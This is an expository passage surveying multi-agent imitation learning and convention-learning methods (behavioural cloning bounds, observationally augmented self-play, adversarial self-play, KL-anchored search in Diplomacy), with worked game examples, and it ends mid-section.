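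A cleverer algorithm would still need this coverage. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for every algorithm that learns from fixed records, there is a zero-sum game with an infinite coefficient in which the algorithm's expected Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100, as much as losing a point on each of 100 steps. Neither unlimited records nor full knowledge of how actions lead from state to state changes this. With that knowledge, an algorithm can work out where Deviate leads, but not what the expert would do there.

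This lower bound concerns games in which some best response to the *experts* already leads out of the recorded states. Stay and Deviate is one of them, because a mover facing the expert responder loses nothing by deviating. If the mover instead lost 0.2 and the responder gained 0.2 when the responder replied correctly, deviating against the expert would be a mistake, and every best response to the experts would stay within the recorded states. Deviating against a responder who guesses would still earn the mover $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.7$ on average.

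Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, use a three-state game of this kind to prove that covering the rational deviations is not enough. For any algorithm working from fixed records, there is a game of $H$ steps in which the expected gap is at least $(H-1)/60$, even though the records cover every best response to the experts. Safe imitation requires records of the states that a best response to *any* policy could reach. If $C_{\max}$ is the coefficient for that larger set and $\Delta$ is the acceptable Nash gap, the number of records every method needs grows at least as fast as $C_{\max}/\Delta^2$. Cloning needs about $C_{\max}^2/\Delta^2$, leaving out factors for the size of the game. Its dependence on $\Delta$ is therefore already the best possible, and its failure is due mainly to the records.

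These results treat every state as unrelated to every other, whereas a neural network may carry over what it learned in one state to a similar one. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) derive a version of the bound in which the records only have to cover the features that describe the states. They tested cloning in a 72-state game in which two players race to the corner of a 3-by-3 grid. The Nash gap fell to zero with one of three ways of describing the states. It remained with the other two even though cloning fitted the training data perfectly, so a designer could not have identified the good description from the fit alone.

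More varied records may help agents generalise better than a larger number of similar ones. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams on recorded play and tested them on new tasks, such as warehouses with a different layout. In the warehouse tests, adding more recorded steps from the same tasks improved results on those tasks but hardly on new ones, while adding records from other tasks improved results on new ones. The tests changed the task but not the partners, so the findings apply to new partners only by analogy.

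### Asking the expert

If the records can't show what the expert would do after Deviate, the learner can query the expert. *Learning Equilibria from Data* proposes two algorithms that do this. Both keep a clone of each expert and improve it over many rounds.

In each round, MAIL-BRO passes the clone's policy to a best-response oracle, a routine that returns the opponent that does best against a given policy. The algorithm has the clone play this opponent, picks a state from their game, and queries the expert for its action there. It then shifts the clone's action probabilities toward the expert's answer. The clone never uses a reward, but the oracle needs access to the payoffs to find a best response.

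MURMAIL does not need the oracle. It uses reinforcement learning to train a responder whose reward in each state is the squared distance between the expert's action probabilities and the clone's. The responder learns to steer the clone toward states where these probabilities differ most, whether or not the differences would reduce the clone's payoff. The algorithm does not have direct access to the expert's probabilities, but it can estimate the squared distance by asking the expert for two independent actions in the same state.

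MAIL-WARM, which Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues introduced in the later paper, collects all its data before imitating the expert. One expert keeps playing the equilibrium while the algorithm trains explorers, in the other player's place, to reach each state at each time step as far as possible. It then records games between the expert and these explorers, and applies ordinary cloning to the expert's moves.

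| Method | What it needs | Growth of expert data with $\Delta$ | Factor when $\Delta$ halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Fixed records with a finite $C_{\max}$ | $\Delta^{-2}$ | 4 |
| MAIL-BRO | Answers from the expert in any state reached, a game to practise in, a best-response oracle | $\Delta^{-4}$ | 16 |
| MURMAIL | Answers from the expert in any state reached, a game to practise in | $\Delta^{-8}$ | 256 |
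| MAIL-WARM | Answers from the expert in any state reached, a game to practise in | $\Delta^{-2}$ | 4 |

In the grid race, the Nash gap of plain cloning stayed constant however many records it received. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both reduced the gap, and MAIL-WARM used far fewer queries. These games are tiny, and the guarantees would be of little use for planning in larger ones. For example, MURMAIL's bound contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-12}$, which is a trillion when $\gamma = 0.9$.

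Viano and colleagues adapted exploring before cloning to neural networks and tested it on Connect Four, where the first player can force a win. Their expert was a program that plays perfectly. They measured how often a clone won when moving first, both against an opponent trained to exploit it and against a series of solvers with added noise.

| Opponent | Plain cloning wins | Exploring, then cloning wins |
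|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

A clone of a perfect player won barely half its games against the noisiest opponent, although the perfect player would have won them all. This is probably because erratic opponents produce positions that never arise in perfect play. Exploration helped a great deal, but the clone still lost or drew most of its games against the opponent trained to exploit it. The experiment also had an expert who could answer any number of questions about any position. People who drive, negotiate or cook together can't, and they may not know how they would act in a situation they have never met.

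### When several experts are matched exactly

Bergerault and colleagues ask what imitation guarantees when each player has its own expert and the clones reproduce the experts' behaviour without error. If the experts visit every state and the clones match how often each state and joint action occurs, the Nash gap is zero, because the records then determine every policy. Both conditions are necessary. If the experts miss some states, a perfect match can still leave a gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game, as in Stay and Deviate played over many steps.

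Matching only how often the experts visit each state is also not enough. In a cooperative game with three states, two experts always choose the same action as each other and earn 2/3 per step on average. Two learned agents that always choose different actions from each other can spend the same share of time in each state as the experts do, but they lose 1 at every step.

Real clones make errors, and the size of those errors is a poor guide to the Nash gap. Bergerault and colleagues construct games in which the clone's only error occurs in a state that the experts rarely visit, but the best response to the clone differs from the expert's choice in every state. They also show that, even in a one-step game with two players and known payoffs, calculating the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is in general at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no efficient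 method is known.

The guarantee improves when every expert has a dominant strategy, one that is a best response whatever the others do. With $n$ players and a cloning error of at most $\varepsilon$ per player, the Nash gap is then at most

$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For two players, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 0.4. If foraging earned 6 in the stag hunt, it would be the best choice with any partner, and copying a forager would be safe. But an agent in such a game needs to know very little about its partners, and neither the driving game nor the ordinary stag hunt has a dominant strategy. For games in between, the bound has an extra term for how far a best response can move when the other players' policies change slightly. Bergerault and colleagues argue that rewarding randomness, as an entropy bonus does, tends to keep this term small.

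### Copying a member and best-responding to the group

An agent that joins a group can try to act as a member would, or try to do as well as possible among the members. These aims coincide when the members play a Nash equilibrium, the agent replaces the member it copies, and the others keep playing as before, because that member's policy is then by definition a best response to theirs. Even the clone in Stay and Deviate does perfectly well among the recorded players, since none of them deviates. It loses only when a new player arrives or someone notices its weakness.

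The two aims diverge when the members are poor players or differ from each other. The stag hunt, where a joint hunt is worth 5 and foraging is worth 1, shows by how much. In each of the villages below, the agent meets a random villager each day.

| Village | An accurate copy earns | A best response earns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone always hunts | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone hunts on 3 days in 10 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
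| Half always hunt, half always forage | 1.75 | 2.5, or 3 if the agent can tell them apart |

In the second village, the clone forages on seven days in ten because the villagers do, although hunting every day would earn more. In the third, a clone trained on all the villagers' records hunts half the time, which no villager does. It would do better to copy only the hunters, but it can't learn this because the records don't include rewards. In other games, copying the partner is a poor choice. If two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and one never gives way, the other's best response is to give way.

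Asking the expert questions doesn't remove this difference. Ross and Bagnell (2014) point out in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that earlier interactive methods neither need nor benefit from information about the cost of actions. Given unlimited answers from the second village, such a method would hunt on exactly three days in ten. A perfect copy of the whole village would not be an equilibrium either, because each clone, like each villager, could gain 0.35 a day by always hunting. The guarantees for multi-agent imitation avoid this problem by assuming that the experts already play a Nash equilibrium.

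Unlike copying, best-responding requires the agent to know the payoffs and to predict what its partners will do once it behaves differently from all of them. The figure of 1.5 for the second village assumes that the villagers keep hunting on three days in ten with a newcomer who hunts every day. Records of the villagers among themselves can't confirm that, because none of them hunts every day.

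## How can a few observations guide self-play to the partners' equilibrium?

Lerer and Peysakhovich built observationally augmented self-play (OSP) on the assumption that a group has already settled on an equilibrium, so a newcomer only has to find out which one. The designer has a simulator of the game and a few records of what members of the group did. The agent learns to play through self-play in the simulator, while the records guide it to the group's equilibrium.

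### The most likely equilibrium

Suppose a town has 20 streets and a driver's policy specifies which side to drive on for each street. There are $2^{20}$ such policies, about a million. A record of a driver keeping left on one street rules out half of them and leaves more than 500,000. But if the only equilibria are keeping left everywhere and keeping right everywhere, the same record is enough to identify which equilibrium the drivers follow.

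In general, the ideal method would choose the equilibrium that makes the records most probable. With $D_i$ for the records of player $i$'s actions, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \quad \text{subject to } \pi_i \in BR(\pi_{-i}) \text{ for every player } i.$$

Here $BR(\pi_{-i})$ contains only policies that are best responses from *every* state, including states that ordinary play never reaches. This requirement lets an agent use the payoffs to infer behaviour that the records don't show. In Stay and Deviate, a clone could not learn how to reply to Deviate, however many records it had. An agent that knows the payoffs and assumes this kind of equilibrium can work out the reply without a record of one, because one reply gives the responder 0 and the other three give −1.

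Solving the problem exactly is practical only in tiny games. In the town with 20 streets, the two drivers have about a trillion possible pairs of policies, and a program would have to check for each pair whether either driver could gain by changing policy. Most games have far more than 20 situations, and this check would also miss equilibria in which players randomise. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore search with self-play, and use the records to make it more likely to end at the right equilibrium.

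### Starting self-play from the records

The theory concerns best-response dynamics, a very simple form of multi-agent learning. One player starts with a random policy, the other switches to a best response to it, and they continue taking turns this way, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. The version that uses the records starts with a policy that is random except in the recorded situations, where it takes the recorded action.

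For example, in a small driving game, two drivers go round a circular route of three streets. Each driver scores 1 for every street where both use the same side, and loses 0.6 each time that driver changes sides between streets. If the partner keeps left on two streets and right on the third, matching the partner on every street scores $3 - 2 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, while keeping left throughout scores 2. The best response is therefore to stay on whichever side the partner uses more often, and the only conventions are left everywhere and right everywhere.

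Best-response dynamics lead to keeping left from four of the eight possible starting plans. If a record shows that the town keeps left on the first street, and the driver overwrites the starting plan to match, six of the eight lead to keeping left. With records from two streets, all eight do. The ideal method would have needed only one record, so starting from the records makes weaker use of them, but it doesn't require anyone to list the equilibria.

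Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a general result of this kind for two-player games whose equilibria involve no randomising and are incompatible with each other. In their proof, a policy $\pi$ is at least as close to an equilibrium policy $A$ as $\pi'$ is if, in every state, $\pi$ takes either the same action as $\pi'$ or the action that $A$ prescribes. A game has *Markov strategic complements* if moving one player's policy closer to an equilibrium always leaves the other player's best response at least as close to that equilibrium as before. The term comes from economics, where two firms' products are strategic complements if one firm producing more makes it worthwhile for the other to do the same. The three-street game has this property because a partner who keeps left on more streets never makes keeping left less attractive.

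Write $\Pi^A$ for the basin of attraction of an equilibrium $A$, and $\bar\Pi^A(D)$ for its basin when the starting policy takes over the actions in a set $D$ of records from $A$. If the game has Markov strategic complements and best-response dynamics always converge, then

$$\Pi^A \subseteq \bar\Pi^A(D),$$

and there is at least one state whose record makes the basin strictly larger. In the three-street game, it grows from four starting plans to six.

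To prove that the basin never shrinks, suppose the dynamics reach $A$ in $k$ steps from some starting policy. Overwriting some of that policy's actions with recorded ones gives a policy at least as close to $A$. By strategic complements, the best response to the new policy is at least as close to $A$ as the best response to the old one, and the same holds at each later step. After $k$ steps the old sequence is at $A$, so the new one must be too.

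We can prove that the basin can grow by starting with a policy outside it and replacing that policy's actions with those of $A$, one state at a time. The last policy in this series is $A$, which is in the basin, so one of the replacements must move the policy into the basin. Observing $A$'s action in that state therefore brings the policy just before the replacement into the basin.

The condition on the game can fail easily. Suppose the drivers in the three-street game may also stay at home for a certain payoff of 2.5. Against a partner who keeps right everywhere, the best response is to keep right and earn 3. If a record then moves the partner to the left on one street, driving earns at most 2, so the best response is to stay at home, which matches neither the driver's earlier choice nor the left convention. The record still helps here, since two starting plans rather than one now lead to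 keeping left, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will. Lerer and Peysakhovich do not show that the games in their experiments meet the condition.

### False conventions and the practical method

Forcing simulated players to repeat the recorded actions throughout training can create conventions that the real game does not have. In an example from Lerer and Peysakhovich, five players each choose A or B and earn 1 for every other player who makes the same choice. The conventions are that everyone plays A or everyone plays B. Suppose the real group plays A, and the simulator forces one player to choose A because a record shows that player choosing it. If the other four play B, each earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching, so training can settle there. The forced player earns 0 and would earn 4 by playing B, so this is not an equilibrium of the real game. An agent trained as one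 of the four would play B in the real group, where everyone else plays A, and earn nothing.

Using the records only at the start avoids this problem, but designers cannot do so directly with a neural network. A table of actions has a separate entry to overwrite for each state, whereas changing a network's action in one state also changes what it does elsewhere. An untrained network has not yet picked up the regularities of the game, so a lesson from a few states is unlikely to carry over sensibly to others. OSP therefore keeps the records in play during training. Each agent adjusts its policy to increase

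$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

Training increases the first term by policy gradient, a standard technique that makes actions more probable when they lead to higher rewards. The second term is the objective of behavioural cloning, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Every agent in the simulator trains this way on the records of the player it stands for, so each agent practises with partners who are also moving toward the recorded convention. The second term does not depend on how often the agent visits the recorded states, whereas if the game gave a bonus for taking recorded actions, the agent could collect more of it by steering toward those states.

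If $\lambda$ stays constant, false conventions can return in a milder form. In the five-player game, suppose one player has $n$ records of A, while the other four have no records and play B. If this player chooses A with probability $p$, the objective is $4(1-p) + \lambda n \log p$, which is largest at $p = \lambda n/4$ as long as that is at most 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and two records, the player chooses A half the time, although A earns nothing. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore suggest annealing $\lambda$ (lowering it gradually to zero), so that any equilibrium at the end of training is one of the real game. This equilibrium may still not be the partners'. In the five-player example, $p$ falls with $\lambda$, and everyone ends up playing B. In their experiments, Lerer and Peysakhovich found a fixed weight good enough and set $\lambda$ to 1.

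### Traffic, language and hunting

In the traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid, each seeing only its surroundings and the position of its current goal. An agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to raise the collision penalty gradually over the first half of training, because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving. Self-play produced some groups that kept left and others that kept right. They then trained new agents with OSP and placed each one among nine members of an existing group.

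Twenty records, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to get the newcomer driving on the group's side of the road, where it earned nearly as much as an agent that had trained with the group. In principle, one well-chosen record could show which of two conventions the group follows. But the researchers sampled records at regular intervals, and a record of a car that is standing still or on an empty road may not show which side it keeps to. Agents trained to clone the same records drove very poorly. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to plot the clones' rewards on a scale that ran down to −200, compared with −10 for the OSP agents.

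In the language game, a speaker with 20 symbols tells a listener which of three landmarks to move to, so the pair can settle on any of the 6,840 codes counted earlier. Cloning was enough to train a speaker, which needs to learn only one symbol for each of three goals. If the records were independent, 16 would cover all three goals 99.5% of the time. A cloned listener failed badly with fewer than 1,024 records, because it has to learn how to move from any position as well as what the symbols mean. With OSP, relatively few records were enough for the listener too, probably because they also include the speaker's symbols. Training on those symbols moves the simulated speaker toward the real code, and the listener can then learn to move by practising with that speaker.

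In both games, the conventions are equally good and self-play finds them about equally easily. In the stag hunt on an 8-by-8 grid, however, self-play never found joint hunting. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore changed the payoffs to produce hunters they could use as partners. They trained agents with plants worth nothing and a reward of 0.1 for stepping on the stag alone, then restored the original payoffs and trained new agents with OSP on records of these hunters. With a moderate number of records, the new agents often learned to hunt, and at best earned almost as much as two hunters who had trained together. They also earned more than pairs trained together without records, which always ended up gathering plants.

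The stag hunt is the most impressive of the three results, because the records led training to an equilibrium it would otherwise have missed. It also shows that exact equilibrium play may not be necessary. The hunters had learned that plants were worthless, so they had no reason to pick one up even when it was one step away. In the original game a plant is worth 1, so a true best response would probably include picking up plants that close.

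The tests otherwise suited the method well. No people took part. All the partners were neural networks that had trained together until their behaviour stabilised, and the records came from the same group that the agent would join. Lerer and Peysakhovich expect OSP's success to depend on the game and on how the training objective combines rewards with records, and they do not claim that it is the final answer to learning conventions.

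### Records of actions alone

Each record in OSP pairs an action with the situation in which someone took it. The situation can be hard to observe, since it may include what another driver saw in the mirror or was thinking. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, point out that a French driver in England can learn a lot just by noticing that everyone keeps left. Their method, adversarial self-play (ASP), adds a third term to the objective. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's actions apart from a collection of real actions recorded without their situations. The new term rewards the agent when the discriminator mistakes its actions for real ones, which pushes the agent to use each action about as often as the group does.

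To see how much this narrows the choice, take a game with $S$ equally likely situations and $A$ actions, in which the convention uses action $i$ in a share $p_i$ of the situations. Of the $A^S$ possible policies, the number that match these frequencies is

$$\frac{S!}{(p_1S)!\,(p_2S)!\cdots(p_AS)!}.$$

With six situations, the formula gives the following counts.

| The convention's actions | Possible policies | Policies with matching frequencies |
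|---|---|---|
| Left in all six situations | 64 | 1 |
| Left in five, right in one | 64 | 6 |
| Left in three, right in three | 64 | 20 |
| Six different actions, one per situation | 46,656 | 720 |

In a town that keeps left everywhere, the agent needs only records without situations. Such records help less when the convention uses its actions equally often. Tucker and colleagues also conclude, from an approximation to this formula, that the benefit shrinks as the number of actions approaches the number of situations. The exact counts do not support this. With six actions, only 1.5% of the policies remain possible, compared with 31% when there are two equally common actions, although that 1.5% still leaves 720 candidates to choose from.

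The agent cannot tell from frequencies alone which action belongs to which situation, so it still needs a few paired records. In one experiment by Tucker and colleagues, a speaker sees where its partner is and sends messages to guide it to a hidden target. They gave the learner 4,096 messages without their situations and between zero and six paired records. With none or one, ASP could not work out what the messages meant. With two, three or four, it did significantly better than both OSP and cloning. They found similar results in a game where three agents have to sort themselves among three levers, and in image-compressing networks, where one network had to decode another's codes. In all three tests, for some number of paired records, ASP matched the results the other methods achieved with twice as many.

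The extra term can also do harm if the collection of actions is too small to be representative, because the discriminator then penalises the agent for doing anything outside it. With a single recorded action, the agent would be pushed to repeat it everywhere. Tucker and colleagues saw this problem early in their work and fixed it by collecting more actions and giving the term less weight. Designers can usually spot the problem because the agent fools the discriminator while its reward in self-play drops.

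### Which should come first?

A designer could also run self-play first and then use the records to correct the result. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared both orders in two games where agents have to learn an existing language. In one, a listener reconstructs an object with six properties from a speaker's description. In the other, the listener picks one image out of ten from an English description taken from written image captions. In both games, the listener learned the language best when all the records came before self-play. Many researchers at the time were instead letting agents invent languages from scratch, hoping to translate them into human ones later.

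Training on the records after self-play can break the agents' code, as a simplified version with ten words for ten shapes shows. Self-play first teaches the agents a code in which each word stands for a different shape. Suppose word 5 means "square" in this code, but in the records word 2 does. Training on the records changes the meaning of word 2 but not word 5. Two words now mean "square", no word stands for the shape that word 2 used to name, and the agents can no longer play the game. If the agents train on the records first, word 2 already means "square" when self-play begins, and they then learn to use the remaining words for the other shapes.

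Lowe and colleagues found that the order of training still mattered when the invented languages were as good as possible. They gave the agents 50 artificial languages that had the same structure as the target and differed from it only in word meanings and word order. Agents that started with these languages still needed three times as many records to learn the target as agents that started with the records.

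Self-play fills gaps in the records with a code that works, but it may not be the one the real speakers use. If records fix four of the ten words, the other six can be assigned in $6! = 720$ ways, all of which earn full reward. The same problem arises for Lerer and Peysakhovich's listener. If its records cover only two of the three landmarks, 18 symbols remain possible for the third. A few records are enough only when the game links the recorded situations to the others, as the penalty for changing sides does in the three-street game. Without that penalty, all eight plans would be conventions, and a record from one street would give no information about the other two.

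In the image game, too, agents did much worse when they trained on the records once, at the start, and then only through self-play than when the two kinds of training alternated. Each round of self-play usually made the agents worse at English, and the next round of training on captions more than made up for it. Lowe and colleagues see self-play as keeping the agents to languages that work in the game, while the captions keep them to English. Their result supports OSP's use of both signals throughout training, although the theorem covers records used only at the start. They caution that the differences among the alternating schedules were small and might not carry over to other tasks. In both games, agents act only once, so neither game tests whether an agent can recover from its own mistakes.

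*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combined the two signals on a much larger scale, training driving agents with 30 minutes of human driving and about 60 years of simulated experience. A KL penalty pulled the agents toward a driver cloned from the human data. In tests among recorded human traffic, which could not react to them, the agents caused collisions in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for plain self-play.

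### Partners who could do better

An OSP agent adopts whatever convention appears in the records. If a village forages, the agent learns to forage, even if the villagers would hunt with anyone who suggested it. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains agents to find out whether a partner can be moved to a better convention. The method uses no records of the partner, so the agent has to learn what it can from the partner's behaviour during a single game.

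Their method first trains many agents by self-play and groups them into conventions by how well they score together. It then trains a second set of agents, each able to follow several of these conventions but not all. The final agent practises with both sets. With a partner from the first set, it has to give in and follow the partner's only convention. With one from the second set, it scores higher by leading the partner to the best convention the partner knows. It therefore learns to try a better convention for a few steps and to give up if the partner does not follow. In a matching game where the partner was committed to the worst convention, it held out for three to six steps before giving in, whereas agents trained by most other methods gave in after one to three.

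In tests where all the partners were simulated, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10–50% over earlier methods with adaptable partners when some conventions are better than others, and losses of 0–5% with partners who have only one convention. The gains vary widely because the games differ. In an assembly game where each way of building the product has a different value, the better version of their agent scored 53.7 with adaptable partners, against 14.5 for the best competitor, because agents trained by the other methods kept waiting for their partners to commit first. The loss with inflexible partners can also be larger than the range in their summary. In another variant of the same game, the agent scored 74.3 with such partners, while the best competitor scored 81.3.

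Steering a partner is harmless when both sides want the same thing, as they do in these games. Lerer and Peysakhovich limit their claims to situations where agents have no reason to depart from cooperation and only need to learn the right convention. They leave situations where interests partly conflict and agents must also coordinate for future work. Their theorem does not assume shared interests, but it assumes that best-response dynamics converge, which may not happen when interests conflict. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock, so the dynamics cycle forever.

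Even where the dynamics converge, the players may disagree about which convention is best. At a narrow bridge, drivers from the north and south both want a rule about who goes first, and each side prefers a rule that lets it go first. A few records would show a newcomer which rule the town follows. But a newcomer from the north that had learned to probe and steer its partners would have reason to test whether the southerners would give way.

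## What does a penalty for departing from human play achieve?

The cloning term in observationally augmented self-play applies only in recorded situations. A designer with more records can first train a clone, which gives action probabilities in every situation, and then penalise the agent wherever its probabilities depart from the clone's. The clone serves as an anchor policy, which stays fixed while the agent learns through self-play. Anchored agents played Diplomacy well against people in 2022, and more recent evidence comes mainly from simulated driving.

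### Habit multiplied by value

Take a single decision. Write $Q(a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ given how the others play, $\tau(a)$ for the anchor's probability of taking it, and $\pi(a)$ for the agent's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

is zero when the two policies agree, and grows as the agent favours actions that the anchor rarely takes. The agent maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$:

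$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

To solve this, define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = \lambda\log(\pi^*(a)/\tau(a)) + \lambda\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, the human policy multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's value.

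The agent copies the anchor when $\lambda$ is large and plays nearly a best response when $\lambda$ is small. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the formula multiplies the anchor's odds of choosing the better action over the other by 7.4 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and by 148 at $\lambda = 0.2$. An action that the anchor never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

Training with this penalty partly corrects the weakness of plain cloning. In Stay and Deviate, the cloned responder guessed among four replies and lost 0.75 on average. An agent anchored to that clone with $\lambda = 0.2$ gives the correct reply 98% of the time and loses 0.02 on average. But it learns this only if the mover deviates during training, and a mover anchored to players who always chose Stay may never deviate.

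Expanding the logarithm in the penalty shows that it is equivalent to an entropy bonus of strength $\lambda$ plus an extra reward of $\lambda\log\tau(a)$ for each action $a$. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the extra reward is the same for every action, and the penalty has the same effect as the entropy bonus alone.

### Two drivers with one anchor

Suppose a clone of a town's drivers keeps left 70% of the time, perhaps because it had too few records to be surer. Two agents train together with this anchor and share one policy, keeping left with probability $p$. Keeping left then earns $p$ and keeping right earns $1-p$, so the policy is the best penalised reply to itself when

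$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\,e^{(2p-1)/\lambda}.$$

A solution is stable if agents that start close to it, and repeatedly replace their policy with the best penalised reply, return to it.

| $\lambda$ | Stable policies (probability of keeping left) | Learning ends on the left if the agents start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | anywhere |
| 0.5 | 93% | anywhere |
| 0.3 | 98% | anywhere |
| 0.2 | 99.7% and 2% | above 36% left |
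| 0.1 | 99.998% and 0.01% | above 45% left |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, 93% is the only solution. The logarithm of the left side, $\log(p/(1-p))$, has a slope in $p$ of at least 4, while the logarithm of the right side has a constant slope of $2/\lambda$, which is also 4, so the two curves can cross only once. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the right side steeper, and the curves may then cross three times. With this anchor, that happens once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.27.

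At $\lambda = 0.2$, the agents can still settle on the wrong side of the road. With a partner who almost always keeps right, keeping right earns nearly 1 more than keeping left, and the anchor's preference for the left adds only $0.2 \times \log(7/3) = 0.17$, far too little to offset this. The anchor does enlarge the basin of attraction for the left, by moving the dividing line from 50% to 36%.

A strong penalty rules out the wrong convention but makes agents follow the right one less reliably. At $\lambda = 0.5$, each agent drives on the wrong side 7% of the time, and two agents choose the same side in only 87% of meetings. The designer can avoid many of these errors by lowering $\lambda$ during training. The agents first reach 93% left, well above the dividing line of 36%, so lowering $\lambda$ to 0.2 then takes them to 99.7%. This works in a game with one decision and two conventions,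 but nobody can draw up such a table for Diplomacy or city traffic.

### Anchored search in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Clones of strong players tend to be weaker than the players themselves. Maia, a chess program that imitates people rated 1900 to 1999 on a public server, plays below that level in all but the fastest games, probably because the people plan ahead and the clone does not. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, let such clones plan while keeping their play close to human play. For chess and Go, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations, and started it from the clone's move probabilities. Earlier work had shown that this search approximately maximises value under a KL penalty for departing from those probabilities.

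Search raised the share of human moves that the strongest Maia model predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%, and that of a Go clone from 57.8% to 58.5%. It also made the programs much stronger, and they won more than 85% of their games against the same clones without search. Search improved both strength and prediction because the clones alone had not captured the players' planning.

Tree search of this kind does not work in Diplomacy, where all players give their orders at once, so Jacob and colleagues devised an algorithm called piKL-hedge. On each turn, it samples up to 30 likely moves for each player from a clone, and a second network trained on human games estimates the value of each combination of moves. The algorithm then simulates the turn over many rounds. In each round, every player chooses a move with probability roughly proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$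 is the average reward that move $a$ would have earned against the others' choices in earlier rounds. The agent then plays its average policy over all the rounds.

Jacob and colleagues prove that this makes each player a no-regret learner for the penalised reward, so its average payoff ends up close to that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, whatever the other players do. They also prove that the KL divergence between the average policy and the anchor ends up no greater than $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the rewards. Roughly, a player could avoid the penalty by copying the anchor, so it has no reason to accept a penalty larger than what it could gain by departing. But the bound does not ensure that agents follow the human convention. In the driving game with $\lambda = 0.2$, the bound is 5, which allows a driver to always keep right, since the divergence of that policy is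 only $\log(1/0.3) = 1.2$.

In Diplomacy, an agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone did against the same opponents. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the agent scored about 5% more than unpenalised search and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, its average score was 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best unpenalised search and 7.9% for the clone. Its lead over unpenalised search was 1.6 points, and each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. Unpenalised search was 23.4 points ahead of the clone, so most of the penalised agent's lead over the clone in that pool came from search. Jacob and colleagues found a similar combination of strength and accuracy in Hanabi.

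### Starting from a clone without the penalty

Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty only when choosing moves, and trained their value network on human games. An agent that also learns by self-play could start from the clone and train without any penalty. In the driving game this would be enough, because keeping left is the best response to partners who keep left 70% of the time, and self-play would then raise the share keeping left to 100%.

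The clone is a good enough starting point when human play both lies in the basin of attraction of the right convention and is close to an equilibrium of the simulated game. The second condition often fails. People leave long gaps between cars because others react slowly, whereas an agent surrounded by copies of itself can safely leave much shorter ones. If a short gap earns even slightly more, self-play that starts from human gaps will shorten them, and nothing stops them from shrinking to distances that would be dangerous among people. With a penalty, the human habit influences the agent throughout training. Suppose a short gap earns 0.1 more and the clone chooses it 2% of the time. An agent trained by plain self-play ends up always choosing it, but an agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ chooses it about 5% of the time.

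Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested this in Diplomacy. They compared DORA, the agent that had learned from scratch, with DNVI, which trained similarly but began with networks trained on human games. As training went on, both agents drifted away from human play and became worse at predicting human orders. In games among a mixed population of programs, DNVI averaged 15% of the score and DORA 13%, so the human starting point gave DNVI little lasting advantage. A third version, which kept its human-trained move proposals fixed until the end of training, reached 20%. Two agents that trained with a KL penalty throughout reached 28% and 29%.

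### Players with different penalties

A single $\lambda$ has to work both for predicting the other players and for choosing the agent's own moves. But people depart from the clone to different degrees, and an agent can predict them well without sharing their weaknesses. Bakhtin and colleagues' algorithm, DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda"), therefore draws $\lambda$ from a distribution that represents a population of players, some close to the clone and some more calculating.

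The steps on each turn are as follows.

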